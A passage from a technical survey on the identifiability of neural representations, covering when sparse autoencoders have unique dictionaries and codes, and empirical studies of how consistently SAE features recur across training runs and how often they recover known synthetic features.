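because all corners are equally far from the centre. This is linear in the horizontal and vertical position. A two-dimensional final layer must therefore contain these two factors up to a linear map and can't contain the polar pair, even if earlier layers compute distances.

Labels thus remove an ambiguity that remains with unlabelled pictures, but only because of how the probabilities depend on the factors. If the log-ratios were linear in distance and direction instead, the same theorem would recover polar coordinates. In either case the theorem recovers the coordinates in which the log-ratios are linear, and calling them the true factors is a further assumption. The theorem also doesn't cover factors that don't affect the labels.

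Zhou and Klindt need more assumptions to get from a linear mixture to individual factors. In one setting, the factors are non-negative and follow exponential distributions determined by the label. Every neuron then encodes one factor if there are exactly as many neurons as factors, all activations are non-negative, and the network keeps its activations small at a fixed level of variation within each class. In simulations, all networks recovered the factors up to a linear map, but individual neurons matched individual factors only when both factors and activations were non-negative. Allowing negative factors substantially weakened the match.

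The evidence from real networks is indirect. If each selective neuron has captured a real factor, other networks trained on similar data should contain a similar neuron. Among four image models, neurons with higher selectivity scores tended to have closer counterparts in the other models, in all twelve directed comparisons. The pattern was weaker in three small language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were 0.158 and 0.135, neither statistically significant. Shared neurons are again evidence only that the systems resemble each other, not that the neurons capture real factors.

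### Too few dimensions

If the representation has fewer than n′ dimensions, Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoder is generically nonlinear in the factors, which means that linear exceptions require special coincidences. The proof supposes that a linear encoder is best and derives a contradiction:

1. With too few dimensions, a linear encoder ignores some direction in the space of factors. Along a line through the origin in this direction, the representation is zero and the network gives every label the same probability.
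2. The true probabilities do change along this line. If the encoder were optimal, no small change to the representation at any point could reduce the loss.
3. This condition has to hold along a whole stretch of the line, where the true probabilities vary exponentially at different rates for different labels. It can then hold only if all labels have the same output vector.
4. Such a network gives every label the same probability for every input, and a slightly informative linear network would do better.

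A small example shows where the curvature comes from. Suppose the labels "right", "top" and "left" have true logits h, v and −h, where h and v are the ball's horizontal and vertical position, and the network has a one-dimensional code c with output weights 1, 0 and −1. When h = 1, the value of c that minimizes the loss is 1.44 for v = −2, 1.00 for v = 0 and 0.34 for v = 2. When h = 0, the best value is 0 for every v. The best code is therefore not linear in h and v, because changing v would have the same effect on a linear code at every h.

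In simulations with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders had lower loss than linear ones when the representation had two, four or six dimensions. With eight or ten dimensions, both reached almost zero divergence from the true probabilities. The experiment confirms where the transition occurs, but a lower loss doesn't measure how nonlinear the representation is.

The number of factors can exceed the number of dimensions without causing this problem, because the problem depends on n′, the number of combinations of factors that affect the labels. If a thousand factors influence the labels through only a hundred combinations, a hundred-dimensional layer can hold all these combinations linearly. This is a form of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Klindt and colleagues had already linked superposition to sparse codes in *From Superposition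 to Sparse Codes* (2025). Recovering the thousand factors from such a layer requires that only a few of them be active at once, among other conditions.

It is unclear which case language models are in. With 50,000 tokens, the log-ratios could in principle depend on up to 49,999 independent combinations, far more than the number of dimensions in GPT-2's final layer. If they depend on more combinations than the final layer has dimensions, the theorem predicts some nonlinearity even after perfect training.

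### Features that need more than one direction

A feature can also be curved when there are enough dimensions. Suppose a model predicts the day of the week and that neighbouring days are easy to confuse. Place the seven days at equal angles θ_y around a circle, let φ be the position in the week that the input suggests, and let the logit of each day be

κ cos(φ − θ_y) = κ cos θ_y cos φ + κ sin θ_y sin φ

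for some constant κ. The logits are linear in cos φ and sin φ but not in φ. By the argument with logits, every two-dimensional final layer with these predictions contains the pair (cos φ, sin φ) up to an invertible linear map. As φ runs through the week, the representation traces a circle in one model and perhaps an ellipse in another, and no single direction contains the whole feature.

The representation here is linear if we take the factor to be the pair (cos φ, sin φ), but not if we take it to be φ. Zhou and Klindt's theory covers the pair because the log-ratios are linear in it, but they leave factors that naturally lie on a curved surface to future work. A linear probe for φ itself would fail on this layer, even though the layer determines φ exactly.

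ICA does not help choose axes for such a feature. If all seven days are equally common, the average fourth power of the representation along any direction in the plane of the circle is 3/8, so a version of ICA based on fourth powers cannot distinguish one pair of axes from another. Two training runs could therefore produce the same circle but different pairs of latents. A method that describes activations as sums of individual directions has to divide the circle among several latents, and the circle's shape alone doesn't determine where the divisions fall.

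## When does a sparse autoencoder have a unique solution?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a long list of directions and represents each activation as a linear combination of a few of them. Researchers often treat the learned directions as a list of the network's features. That is risky if another list, or another combination from the same list, would fit the activations equally well.

### A linear decoder with more directions than dimensions

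Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, write the usual SAE as

z = σ(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is an activation with n coordinates and z is a code with M latents, where M is usually several times n. The M columns of D are directions of length 1, and together they form the dictionary. W and b are learned weights, and σ is a function that makes the code sparse. In one common design, σ is a ReLU and the loss penalises the size of the code:

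loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The L1 norm of a code is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the others to zero.

The linear decoder rules out most of the alternative solutions in the impossibility theorem, because undoing a rotated-Gaussian map generally takes a nonlinear decoder. A linear decoder can still undo a linear mixing of the latents, but such mixing usually destroys sparsity. For example, rotating a code with one active latent by 45 degrees gives a code with two. Sparsity therefore helps rule out linear mixtures in an SAE, roughly as non-Gaussianity does in linear ICA.

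However, an overcomplete dictionary D, which has more directions than dimensions, has its own ambiguity. Some nonzero codes z satisfy Dz = 0, and adding one of them to any code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, these codes fill a space of at least 3,328 dimensions. Even if the true dictionary were known, infinitely many codes would fit each activation, and only the sparsity requirement could narrow them down.

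### One activation, two codes

Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

a₀ = (1, 0), a₆₀ = (0.5, 0.87) and a₁₂₀ = (−0.5, 0.87)

The middle direction is the sum of the other two, a₆₀ = a₀ + a₁₂₀. The activation x = (1.5, 0.87) therefore has two descriptions:

x = a₀ + a₆₀ = 2a₀ + a₁₂₀

The corresponding codes are (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Both have two active latents and reconstruct x perfectly, but only one includes the 60-degree feature.

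An L1 penalty favours the code (1, 1, 0) over (2, 0, 1). Every code that reconstructs x has the form (1 + t, 1 − t, t). For t between 0 and 1, no entry is negative and the L1 norm is 2 + t, which is smallest at t = 0. A rule that only limits the number of active latents to two allows both codes, and also (0, 2, −1) if the SAE allows negative entries. The encoder's weights then determine which code it outputs, and these weights may differ between training runs.

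The code with the lowest L1 norm may not be the true one. If the network had really combined 2a₀ with a₁₂₀, the SAE's code would include a feature that wasn't active. Similarly, if the features at 0 and 120 degrees are both active with strength 1, their sum is a₆₀, so both the L1 penalty and a preference for fewer active latents favour a code with only the 60-degree feature.

### Three conditions for a unique code

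*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) lists three properties of a dictionary D that can guarantee unique sparse codes. The most exact is the spark, the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different codes with at most k active latents each. If an activation did have two such codes, their difference z would have at most 2k nonzero entries and satisfy Dz = 0, so 2k or fewer directions would be linearly dependent.

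In the example, any two directions are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active latent are unique because the spark is more than twice the number of active latents, but codes with two may not be. Directions chosen at random in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769, which is enough for uniqueness up to k = 384. But computing the spark of a given large dictionary is not feasible in general, and the condition doesn't account for directions that are almost dependent. If we tilt a₆₀ slightly out of the plane, the three directions become independent and the codes become unique, but both codes are acceptable again if we allow a tiny reconstruction error.

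The coherence μ is easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine between two different directions. Any set of s directions is independent if (s − 1)μ is less than 1, so codes with k active latents are unique if

(2k − 1) μ < 1

The example has μ = 0.5, which again guarantees uniqueness for k = 1 but not for k = 2. (Wang and colleagues give the looser condition (k − 1)μ < 1, but the three directions satisfy it for k = 2 and still allow two codes.)

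An SAE of realistic size can't meet the coherence condition. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, cite the Welch bound, which implies that the average squared cosine between different directions is at least

(M − n) / (n(M − 1))

For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions this is about 0.001, so at least one pair has an absolute cosine of 0.033 or more. Even for the best possible dictionary, the guarantee therefore covers at most 15 active latents, while SAEs of this size often use 40. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that the cosines between random directions are typically of order 1/√n, but the largest among 8 million pairs can be expected to be about 0.19, which lowers the guarantee to three active latents. The condition is so strict because it treats every pair as if its cosine were as large as the largest one.

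The restricted isometry property (RIP) considers groups of directions instead of pairs. It requires a constant δ below 1 such that

(1 − δ) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. In other words, decoding a sparse code must roughly preserve its length. If this holds for codes with 2k active latents, we can apply it to the difference between two codes z and z′ for the same activation. If both reconstruct the activation to within a distance e, then

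‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2e / √(1 − δ)

The RIP guarantees more than the spark does, since any two sparse codes that reconstruct the same input almost perfectly must be nearly equal. It is just as hard to verify, because every group of 2k directions must be checked.

### Is the dictionary unique too?

These conditions concern codes for a known dictionary, but an SAE has to learn the dictionary as well. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem from earlier work on dictionary learning to this case. They consider data generated from a particular set of

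k · (M choose k)²

codes, each with at most k active latents. If two dictionaries both give unique codes at this sparsity and both reproduce the data exactly, they must be the same apart from the order and scale of their columns. The codes then match too.

For 16,384 directions and only two active latents, the theorem's sufficient number of codes is about 36 quadrillion, while the largest training set in the paper has 500 million tokens. A smaller dataset might still determine the dictionary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

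Low reconstruction error is not evidence that an SAE's codes are unique. Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE encourages unique codes. If the encoder recovers every sparse code from its decoded activation, so that E(Dz) = z, two codes with the same activation must be equal. But the reconstruction loss only measures how close D·E(x) is to x, and D·E(x) = x is a weaker condition. In the example with three directions, an encoder that returns (1, 1, 0) for x reconstructs it perfectly but never recovers (2, 0, 1).

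Their experiments measure the similarity of two dictionaries by matching the directions one to one and averaging the absolute cosines of the pairs. On synthetic data with 16 true features in eight dimensions, three active at a time, a TopK SAE scored 0.97 against the true dictionary and a standard SAE scored 0.63. By a rough calculation, two unrelated random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6, so the standard SAE had learned very little of the true dictionary. The TopK SAE had the correct number of directions and the correct k, both of which are unknown for a real network.

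The results were worse when the number of latents didn't match the number of true features. With 160 latents for 80 features, the SAE matched the true dictionary well (0.95), but separate runs matched each other less well (0.77). The score against the truth counts only the best 80 latents, whereas the score between runs includes the spare ones. With 80 latents for 800 features, the scores fell to 0.75 against the truth and 0.60 between runs.

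On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached a similarity of about 0.80 between runs. This agreement is substantial, since unrelated dictionaries would score below 0.15. Latents that were active more often agreed more closely, with similarity averaging 0.96 for the 33 most frequent and 0.51 for the 127 rarest. However, 0.80 is a best case, because Song and colleagues chose each SAE's settings by how well its runs agreed.

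### Putting the latents in order

Wang and colleagues try to remove the remaining ambiguity in the order of the latents. Their ordered SAE has to reconstruct activations from only the first latent, from the first two, and so on, so the most useful latents should come first. They state that if the spark is greater than 2k and no code has negative entries, training to the lowest possible loss recovers the true dictionary in order of frequency. This order seems to also require features of similar strength. A feature that is active in 40% of inputs with strength 10 reduces the error more than one that is active in 60% with strength 1, so minimizing the loss would put the rarer feature first.

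In a simulation with 100 features in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAE's dictionary had a similarity of 0.81 to the true dictionary, compared with 0.48 for a plain TopK SAE. The plain SAE also had more than three times the reconstruction error, which suggests it had not reached its best solution, so much of the gain may come from easier training rather than a smaller set of solutions. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, ordered SAEs put their latents in a more consistent order than Matryoshka SAEs, which order latents only in large groups. The ordered SAEs' dictionaries were less similar between runs overall, although their earliest latents were more similar.

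The order of the latents is a harmless ambiguity. Fixing the order doesn't help choose between the codes (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) when both use the same three directions.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that even a perfectly reproducible dictionary may not give reproducible codes. They construct a dictionary that includes two pairs of directions spanning the same plane. Either pair can produce any point in the plane, so an encoder that uses one pair reconstructs as well as an encoder that uses the other. The proof shows only that such dictionaries exist. All the directions in the constructed dictionary lie in a space of just k dimensions, which one would not expect of a dictionary trained on varied activations.

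They also prove a positive result with a weaker version of the RIP that covers only the combinations of latents that occur in the data. Take the active latents of two independent inputs and combine them into one set S. The approximate RIP requires the inequality to hold for all codes whose active latents are those in S, for almost every such pair of inputs. Two SAEs then have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if they both satisfy this condition, reconstruct almost every input with a small error, and meet two requirements on the codes:

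- Any latent can be the only one that two inputs have in common, and any two latents can occur in separate inputs that share none.
- Whenever a particular set of k latents is active, their values vary in all k dimensions, instead of always rising and falling together.

The differences between the two SAEs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. Nelson and colleagues had to strengthen the second requirement after the paper was accepted, when they formalised the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The original requirement would have had to hold for a pair of SAEs jointly, which is much harder to justify than a condition on each SAE separately.

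To measure how well a trained SAE meets the approximate RIP, they compute

R(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different directions in S. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, R is about 0.10. A TopK SAE trained on Pythia-160M scored 0.18, so latents that are active together tend to have more similar directions than chance would produce. Adding R to the loss lowered this to 0.11. However, R is an average and can hide a serious failure. Two almost identical directions among 80 add only 0.025 to R, but they push δ close to 1, and the SAE can then shift activity freely from one to the other.

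### How much did the modified SAE help?

Unlike a TopK SAE, the modified SAE, called iSAE, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, so latents can also be negative, and includes the penalty on R. A single linear map followed by TopK may be too simple to find the best sparse code, even with a good dictionary, so another version, iSAE-ME, replaces the one-step encoder with five steps, each of which corrects the code from the previous step.

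The table compares separate training runs. The dictionary score is the average absolute cosine between matched directions. The code score is the number of active latents that two codes share, divided by the number active in either. DINOv2 is an image model.

| SAE | Synthetic: dictionary | Synthetic: codes | Pythia-160M: dictionary | Pythia-160M: codes | DINOv2: dictionary | DINOv2: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
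| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| TopK with negative entries | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

On the synthetic data, iSAE-ME was almost perfectly reproducible. The plain TopK SAE was at a disadvantage because about half of the true codes' active entries were negative, and it couldn't represent each of those with a single latent.

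The results on real activations are much less clear. Two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M had a code score of 0.40, which means they shared roughly 23 of 40 active latents per input, although their dictionaries were fairly similar. Allowing negative entries raised this to about 31. Adding the penalty on R then lowered it to about 28, and the multi-step encoder lowered it to about 22. The gain on Pythia-160M therefore came from allowing negative entries, not from the change that the theorem motivates. The penalty did help on DINOv2. It also helped on both models when Nelson and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a standard search algorithm for sparse codes, which suggests that the dictionaries had improved but that the trained encoders often did not produce better codes from them.

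iSAE-ME had the lowest reconstruction error on both real models and the lowest code scores. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in optimisation. Whatever the cause, better reconstruction again failed to make the solution more reproducible.

The remaining error is too large for the theory to guarantee much. The activations have length 1, and the TopK SAE's average squared error on Pythia-160M was 0.166, or a distance of about 0.41. For 80 random directions, 1 − δ is at most about 0.46. Under the RIP inequality, two codes for the same activation could then differ by 1.2, which is more than the activation's length.

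### Two theories of recovery

Two theoretical papers from 2025 address the recovery of true features, not just agreement between runs, and reach nearly opposite conclusions. Both assume that each activation is a linear combination x = Vh, where the columns of V are the directions of the true features and h contains their nonnegative strengths.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, conclude that SAEs generally fail to recover h unless it is extremely sparse. They study an SAE without biases, in which the encoder and decoder share their weights. If the directions of overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, they derive that the true directions are an optimal choice of weights. The SAE then returns

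ReLU(VᵀVh)

which can differ greatly from h. In one of their examples, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns the strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature has shrunk to 0.2 and another has disappeared. But no method could do better from this activation alone, because the opposite features cancel before the SAE receives it. The strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation.

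In another example, the SAE fails for a different reason. Three directions are 120 degrees apart, so their sum is zero, and the features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged, so here too part of the information is lost. The resulting code (0.4, 0.2, 0) reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the SAE's one-step encoder doesn't produce it. A better encoder could therefore recover some of what this SAE misses.

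The theory's positive results hold as the probability that any given feature is active approaches zero. Almost every nonzero activation then contains a single feature, so nothing cancels and the SAE returns the correct strengths. Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique in this limit if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. For a ReLU SAE, this seems to need a further condition, because their loss has no sparsity penalty. Suppose four features have directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. An SAE with these four directions reconstructs every point in the plane, and so does one with directions at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. Both have zero loss, however sparse the features are. An L1 penalty would exclude the second SAE, because it needs two active latents to represent each feature.

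For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix many features. This reweighting improved interpretability in their experiments, but it can't restore feature strengths that have cancelled out.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a more optimistic result about the directions alone. They allow several active features per activation but require features to have nearly orthogonal directions and rarely occur together. Among the activations that contain one feature, the fraction that also contain any given other feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is now the number of features. Features must also have substantial average strength when active.

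This helps because the average of all the activations that contain one feature points almost exactly along that feature's direction. That feature contributes to every one of them, while each other feature contributes to only a few. Any other set of directions that meets the conditions and reproduces the data must therefore either nearly match the original set, apart from order and scale, or split some features into several parts. The theorem applies even when the number of features is unknown, and the smallest such set is taken as the true one.

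| | Cui and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per activation | At most one, in the limit | Up to a fixed number |
| Directions of different features | At right angles or further apart | All nearly at right angles |
| Joint occurrence | Features are active independently | Any two features rarely occur together |
| What the SAE should recover | Exact strengths of all features | Directions, apart from splitting |

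The two results are compatible because recovering directions is easier than recovering strengths, and because nearly orthogonal features don't cancel as opposite ones do. Cui and colleagues also assume a restrictive geometry. At most 2n directions in n dimensions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and researchers typically look for many more features than that.

Chen and colleagues also analyse a training algorithm that adjusts each latent's bias so that the latent is active on a chosen fraction of inputs. They prove that, for a simplified version of the algorithm and randomly chosen directions, at least one latent converges to each true feature. In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery dropped sharply as joint occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%. These SAEs had 2,048 latents, eight times the number of features, so some latents could match no feature even if every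 feature had a matching latent.

On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, their method was more consistent across seeds than TopK, but an SAE with an L1 penalty was even more consistent in three of four comparisons. Song and colleagues, however, found that TopK was among the most consistent designs. The two studies used different models and measures, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

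### Do language-model activations meet the conditions?

Language-model activations probably don't meet the conditions of either theory. SAEs commonly need dozens of active latents per token and still leave a noticeable error, so most activations can't consist of a single feature. Many features also probably occur together too often. A punctuation feature, for example, accompanies a comma feature 100% of the time, while the theorem of Chen and colleagues requires that share to be far below 1% when there are 10,000 features. Some features, such as the days of the week, may also be curved or need several directions, in which case there is no true list of single directions to recover.

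In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models because the models' features are correlated. The measurements on Pythia-160M support this view, since directions that were active together were more similar than random ones.

Miller and colleagues therefore change the model to suit the SAE. They first train an SAE with 65,536 latents, 20 of them active at a time, and add the squared dot products between different dictionary directions to its loss. Then they insert it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, freeze the dictionary, and adjust the rest of the model to work with it. The later layers receive only the combination of directions that the sparse code specifies.

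The directions moved closer to orthogonal as the penalty increased. Accuracy on school mathematics problems hardly changed. When the researchers switched off the latent for one first name and switched on the latent for another, the new name appeared in 75% of the answers with the strongest penalty and in 62% with no penalty.

Barez and colleagues write that this approach gives activations a unique representation and makes the features reliably recoverable. Miller and colleagues more cautiously call it a possible route to better identifiability. They trained one SAE on Gemma for each of four penalty strengths, so the comparison doesn't show whether another run would find the same dictionary. Their penalty lowers the average overlap between directions, but uniqueness can fail because of one small group of dependent directions. The features are also those of the adjusted model, and the original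 Gemma may have computed its answers with different features.

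## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features, or the true ones?

Without a guarantee that SAEs have a unique solution on real activations, researchers have to measure how much SAEs differ and how often they find the true features. Measuring the differences only takes several training runs on one network. Checking whether the features are true requires activations whose features are already known, and so far only synthetic activations meet that requirement.

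### How many latents do two runs share?

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same activations in the same order, with only their random initial weights differing. It matches their latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. The matching is done once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder's weight vectors. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

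Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them, and two with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%. The threshold for counting a latent as shared was a cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees, which isn't very strict but is far above chance. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others would have a cosine of only about 0.15. The 0.80 that Song and colleagues found on Pythia-160M isn't directly comparable, because it is an average cosine, not a share of latents, and their SAEs were smaller.

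Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these latents were hard to interpret, but some were not. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.87, compared with an average of 0.72 for all latents, yet its cosine similarity to the closest latent in another run was 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses some features that people would consider meaningful.

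The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. One possible reason is that an L1 penalty can favor one code over another when TopK treats them as equally good.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the loss. This differs from the ambiguity in the uniqueness theorems, because better training could avoid a poor local optimum but couldn't distinguish between two equally good solutions. Comparing seeds doesn't show which explanation applies.

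Agreement can also be much lower, even with an L1 penalty. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained SAEs with 512 latents on a 128-neuron layer of networks that solve differential equations. Matched directions from different SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity between 0.33 and 0.37, and only 1% to 2% of the pairs exceeded 0.7. By a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of this size would average about 0.25. The SAEs averaged 77 to 141 active latents per input, but no overcomplete dictionary in 128 dimensions can guarantee unique codes with more than 64 active latents.

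Patil and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine their main finding, that removing a latent's contribution changes the network's solution mostly in a limited region. However, they cite stability across separately trained physics networks, which doesn't show that different SAEs trained on the same network would give the same result.

### Does a larger dictionary contain the same features?

Changing the number of latents also changes what an SAE finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further. The paper tests completeness by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller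 SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE represents it twice.

In one study, researchers trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction if the latent's cosine with every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. The smaller SAEs had therefore left out some information entirely, not just described it more coarsely.

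Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both reconstruct every input, but the larger SAE has no latent for "blue". If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each is active with strength 1, their sum has length 1.41, so using the combined latent lowers the L1 norm from 2 to 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours the combined latent even if the network stores colour and shape separately.

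To look for such combinations in real SAEs, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It decomposed a latent for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The components often resembled latents from smaller SAEs. They aren't necessarily the true features, since the second SAE is also trained to produce sparse descriptions, and a network could still use "Einstein" as a single unit. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical features exist and suggest trying several dictionary sizes for each task.

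### What do the unstable latents contribute?

The overlap figures count every latent equally, however small its effect. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on a layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average share was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

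They then removed latents and measured the damage. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the experiment removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction, and GPT-2's next-token predictions became only slightly worse when the model ran on the altered reconstruction. Removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage.

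Stable and unstable latents also tended to respond to different things. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the descriptions of stable latents. The word "phrase" was more common for stable latents, appearing in 32.0% of descriptions compared with 4.1% for unstable ones.

The unstable latents had more in common across runs than their individual directions suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents also accounted for much of the variation among another's. Two runs can therefore cover much the same region of activation space with different axes.

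A synthetic example reproduces this behaviour. It has 100 features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of the features lie in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run. Latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although they covered a similar region in each run.

These results qualify Paulo and Belrose's finding. Two SAEs may differ in many latents but share those that matter most for reconstruction and prediction, and some of the remaining difference is only in the choice of axes. But the masking experiment used GPT-2, so it doesn't show how much the unshared 70% of latents contribute in the much larger SAEs on Llama. The shared region is also large. The effective dimension of the unstable latents was about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. An average over all tokens is also weak evidence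 about a latent that matters only on a few unusual inputs. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic example shows one way instability can arise, not that every unstable latent arises this way.

More training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a larger difference, as the next table shows for the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance is the fraction of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs.

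| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. The ReLU SAE was by far the most stable but had the worst reconstruction, so choosing SAEs by reconstruction alone would tend to favor the less reproducible ones.

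A single SAE may still be enough to guess which latents are stable. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three seeds. About 64% of the latents reappeared in both other runs with 64 active latents, but only about 3% did with 256. That is the largest number of active latents for which unique codes are possible in this 512-dimensional layer.

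Latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to be stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated directions to be easier to find again. This property alone predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.82. Adding five other measurements from the same run raised the AUROC to 0.87, compared with 0.61 for activation frequency alone. With 64 active latents, the activations of stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of their matches, and at most 0.03 with those of the second-best matches. The threshold of 0.7 therefore seems to identify real counterparts, at least in this model.

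### When runs agree on the wrong features

Two SAEs that share only 30% of their latents can't both have the complete list of true features. Agreement between SAEs wouldn't prove that their list is right, because training runs share their architecture, loss, data and dictionary size, and so can share mistakes. In the example with colours and shapes, every SAE with nine latents could learn the same nine combinations. SAEs trained from different seeds would then agree perfectly, even though the network stores six features.

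The experiments may overstate agreement in a similar way. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave the data to each run in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes the latents easier to match. Sharing initial weights can have the same effect. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that an earlier study's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of these SAEs depended on that shared seed.

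### How many known features do SAEs recover?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic activations whose true features were known. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them with random strengths. Each SAE was set up to match the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. Researchers don't have this information for a real network.

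When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none of them, yet each explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them, and the other designs failed because of the way they learn.

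In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. These percentages somewhat overstate the failure, because under the experiment's distribution the most frequent 7% to 9% of features account for roughly 50% to 60% of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43% account for about 99%. The rarest features appear about three times per million samples. The version with equally common features is therefore clearer evidence that good reconstruction doesn't imply recovery.

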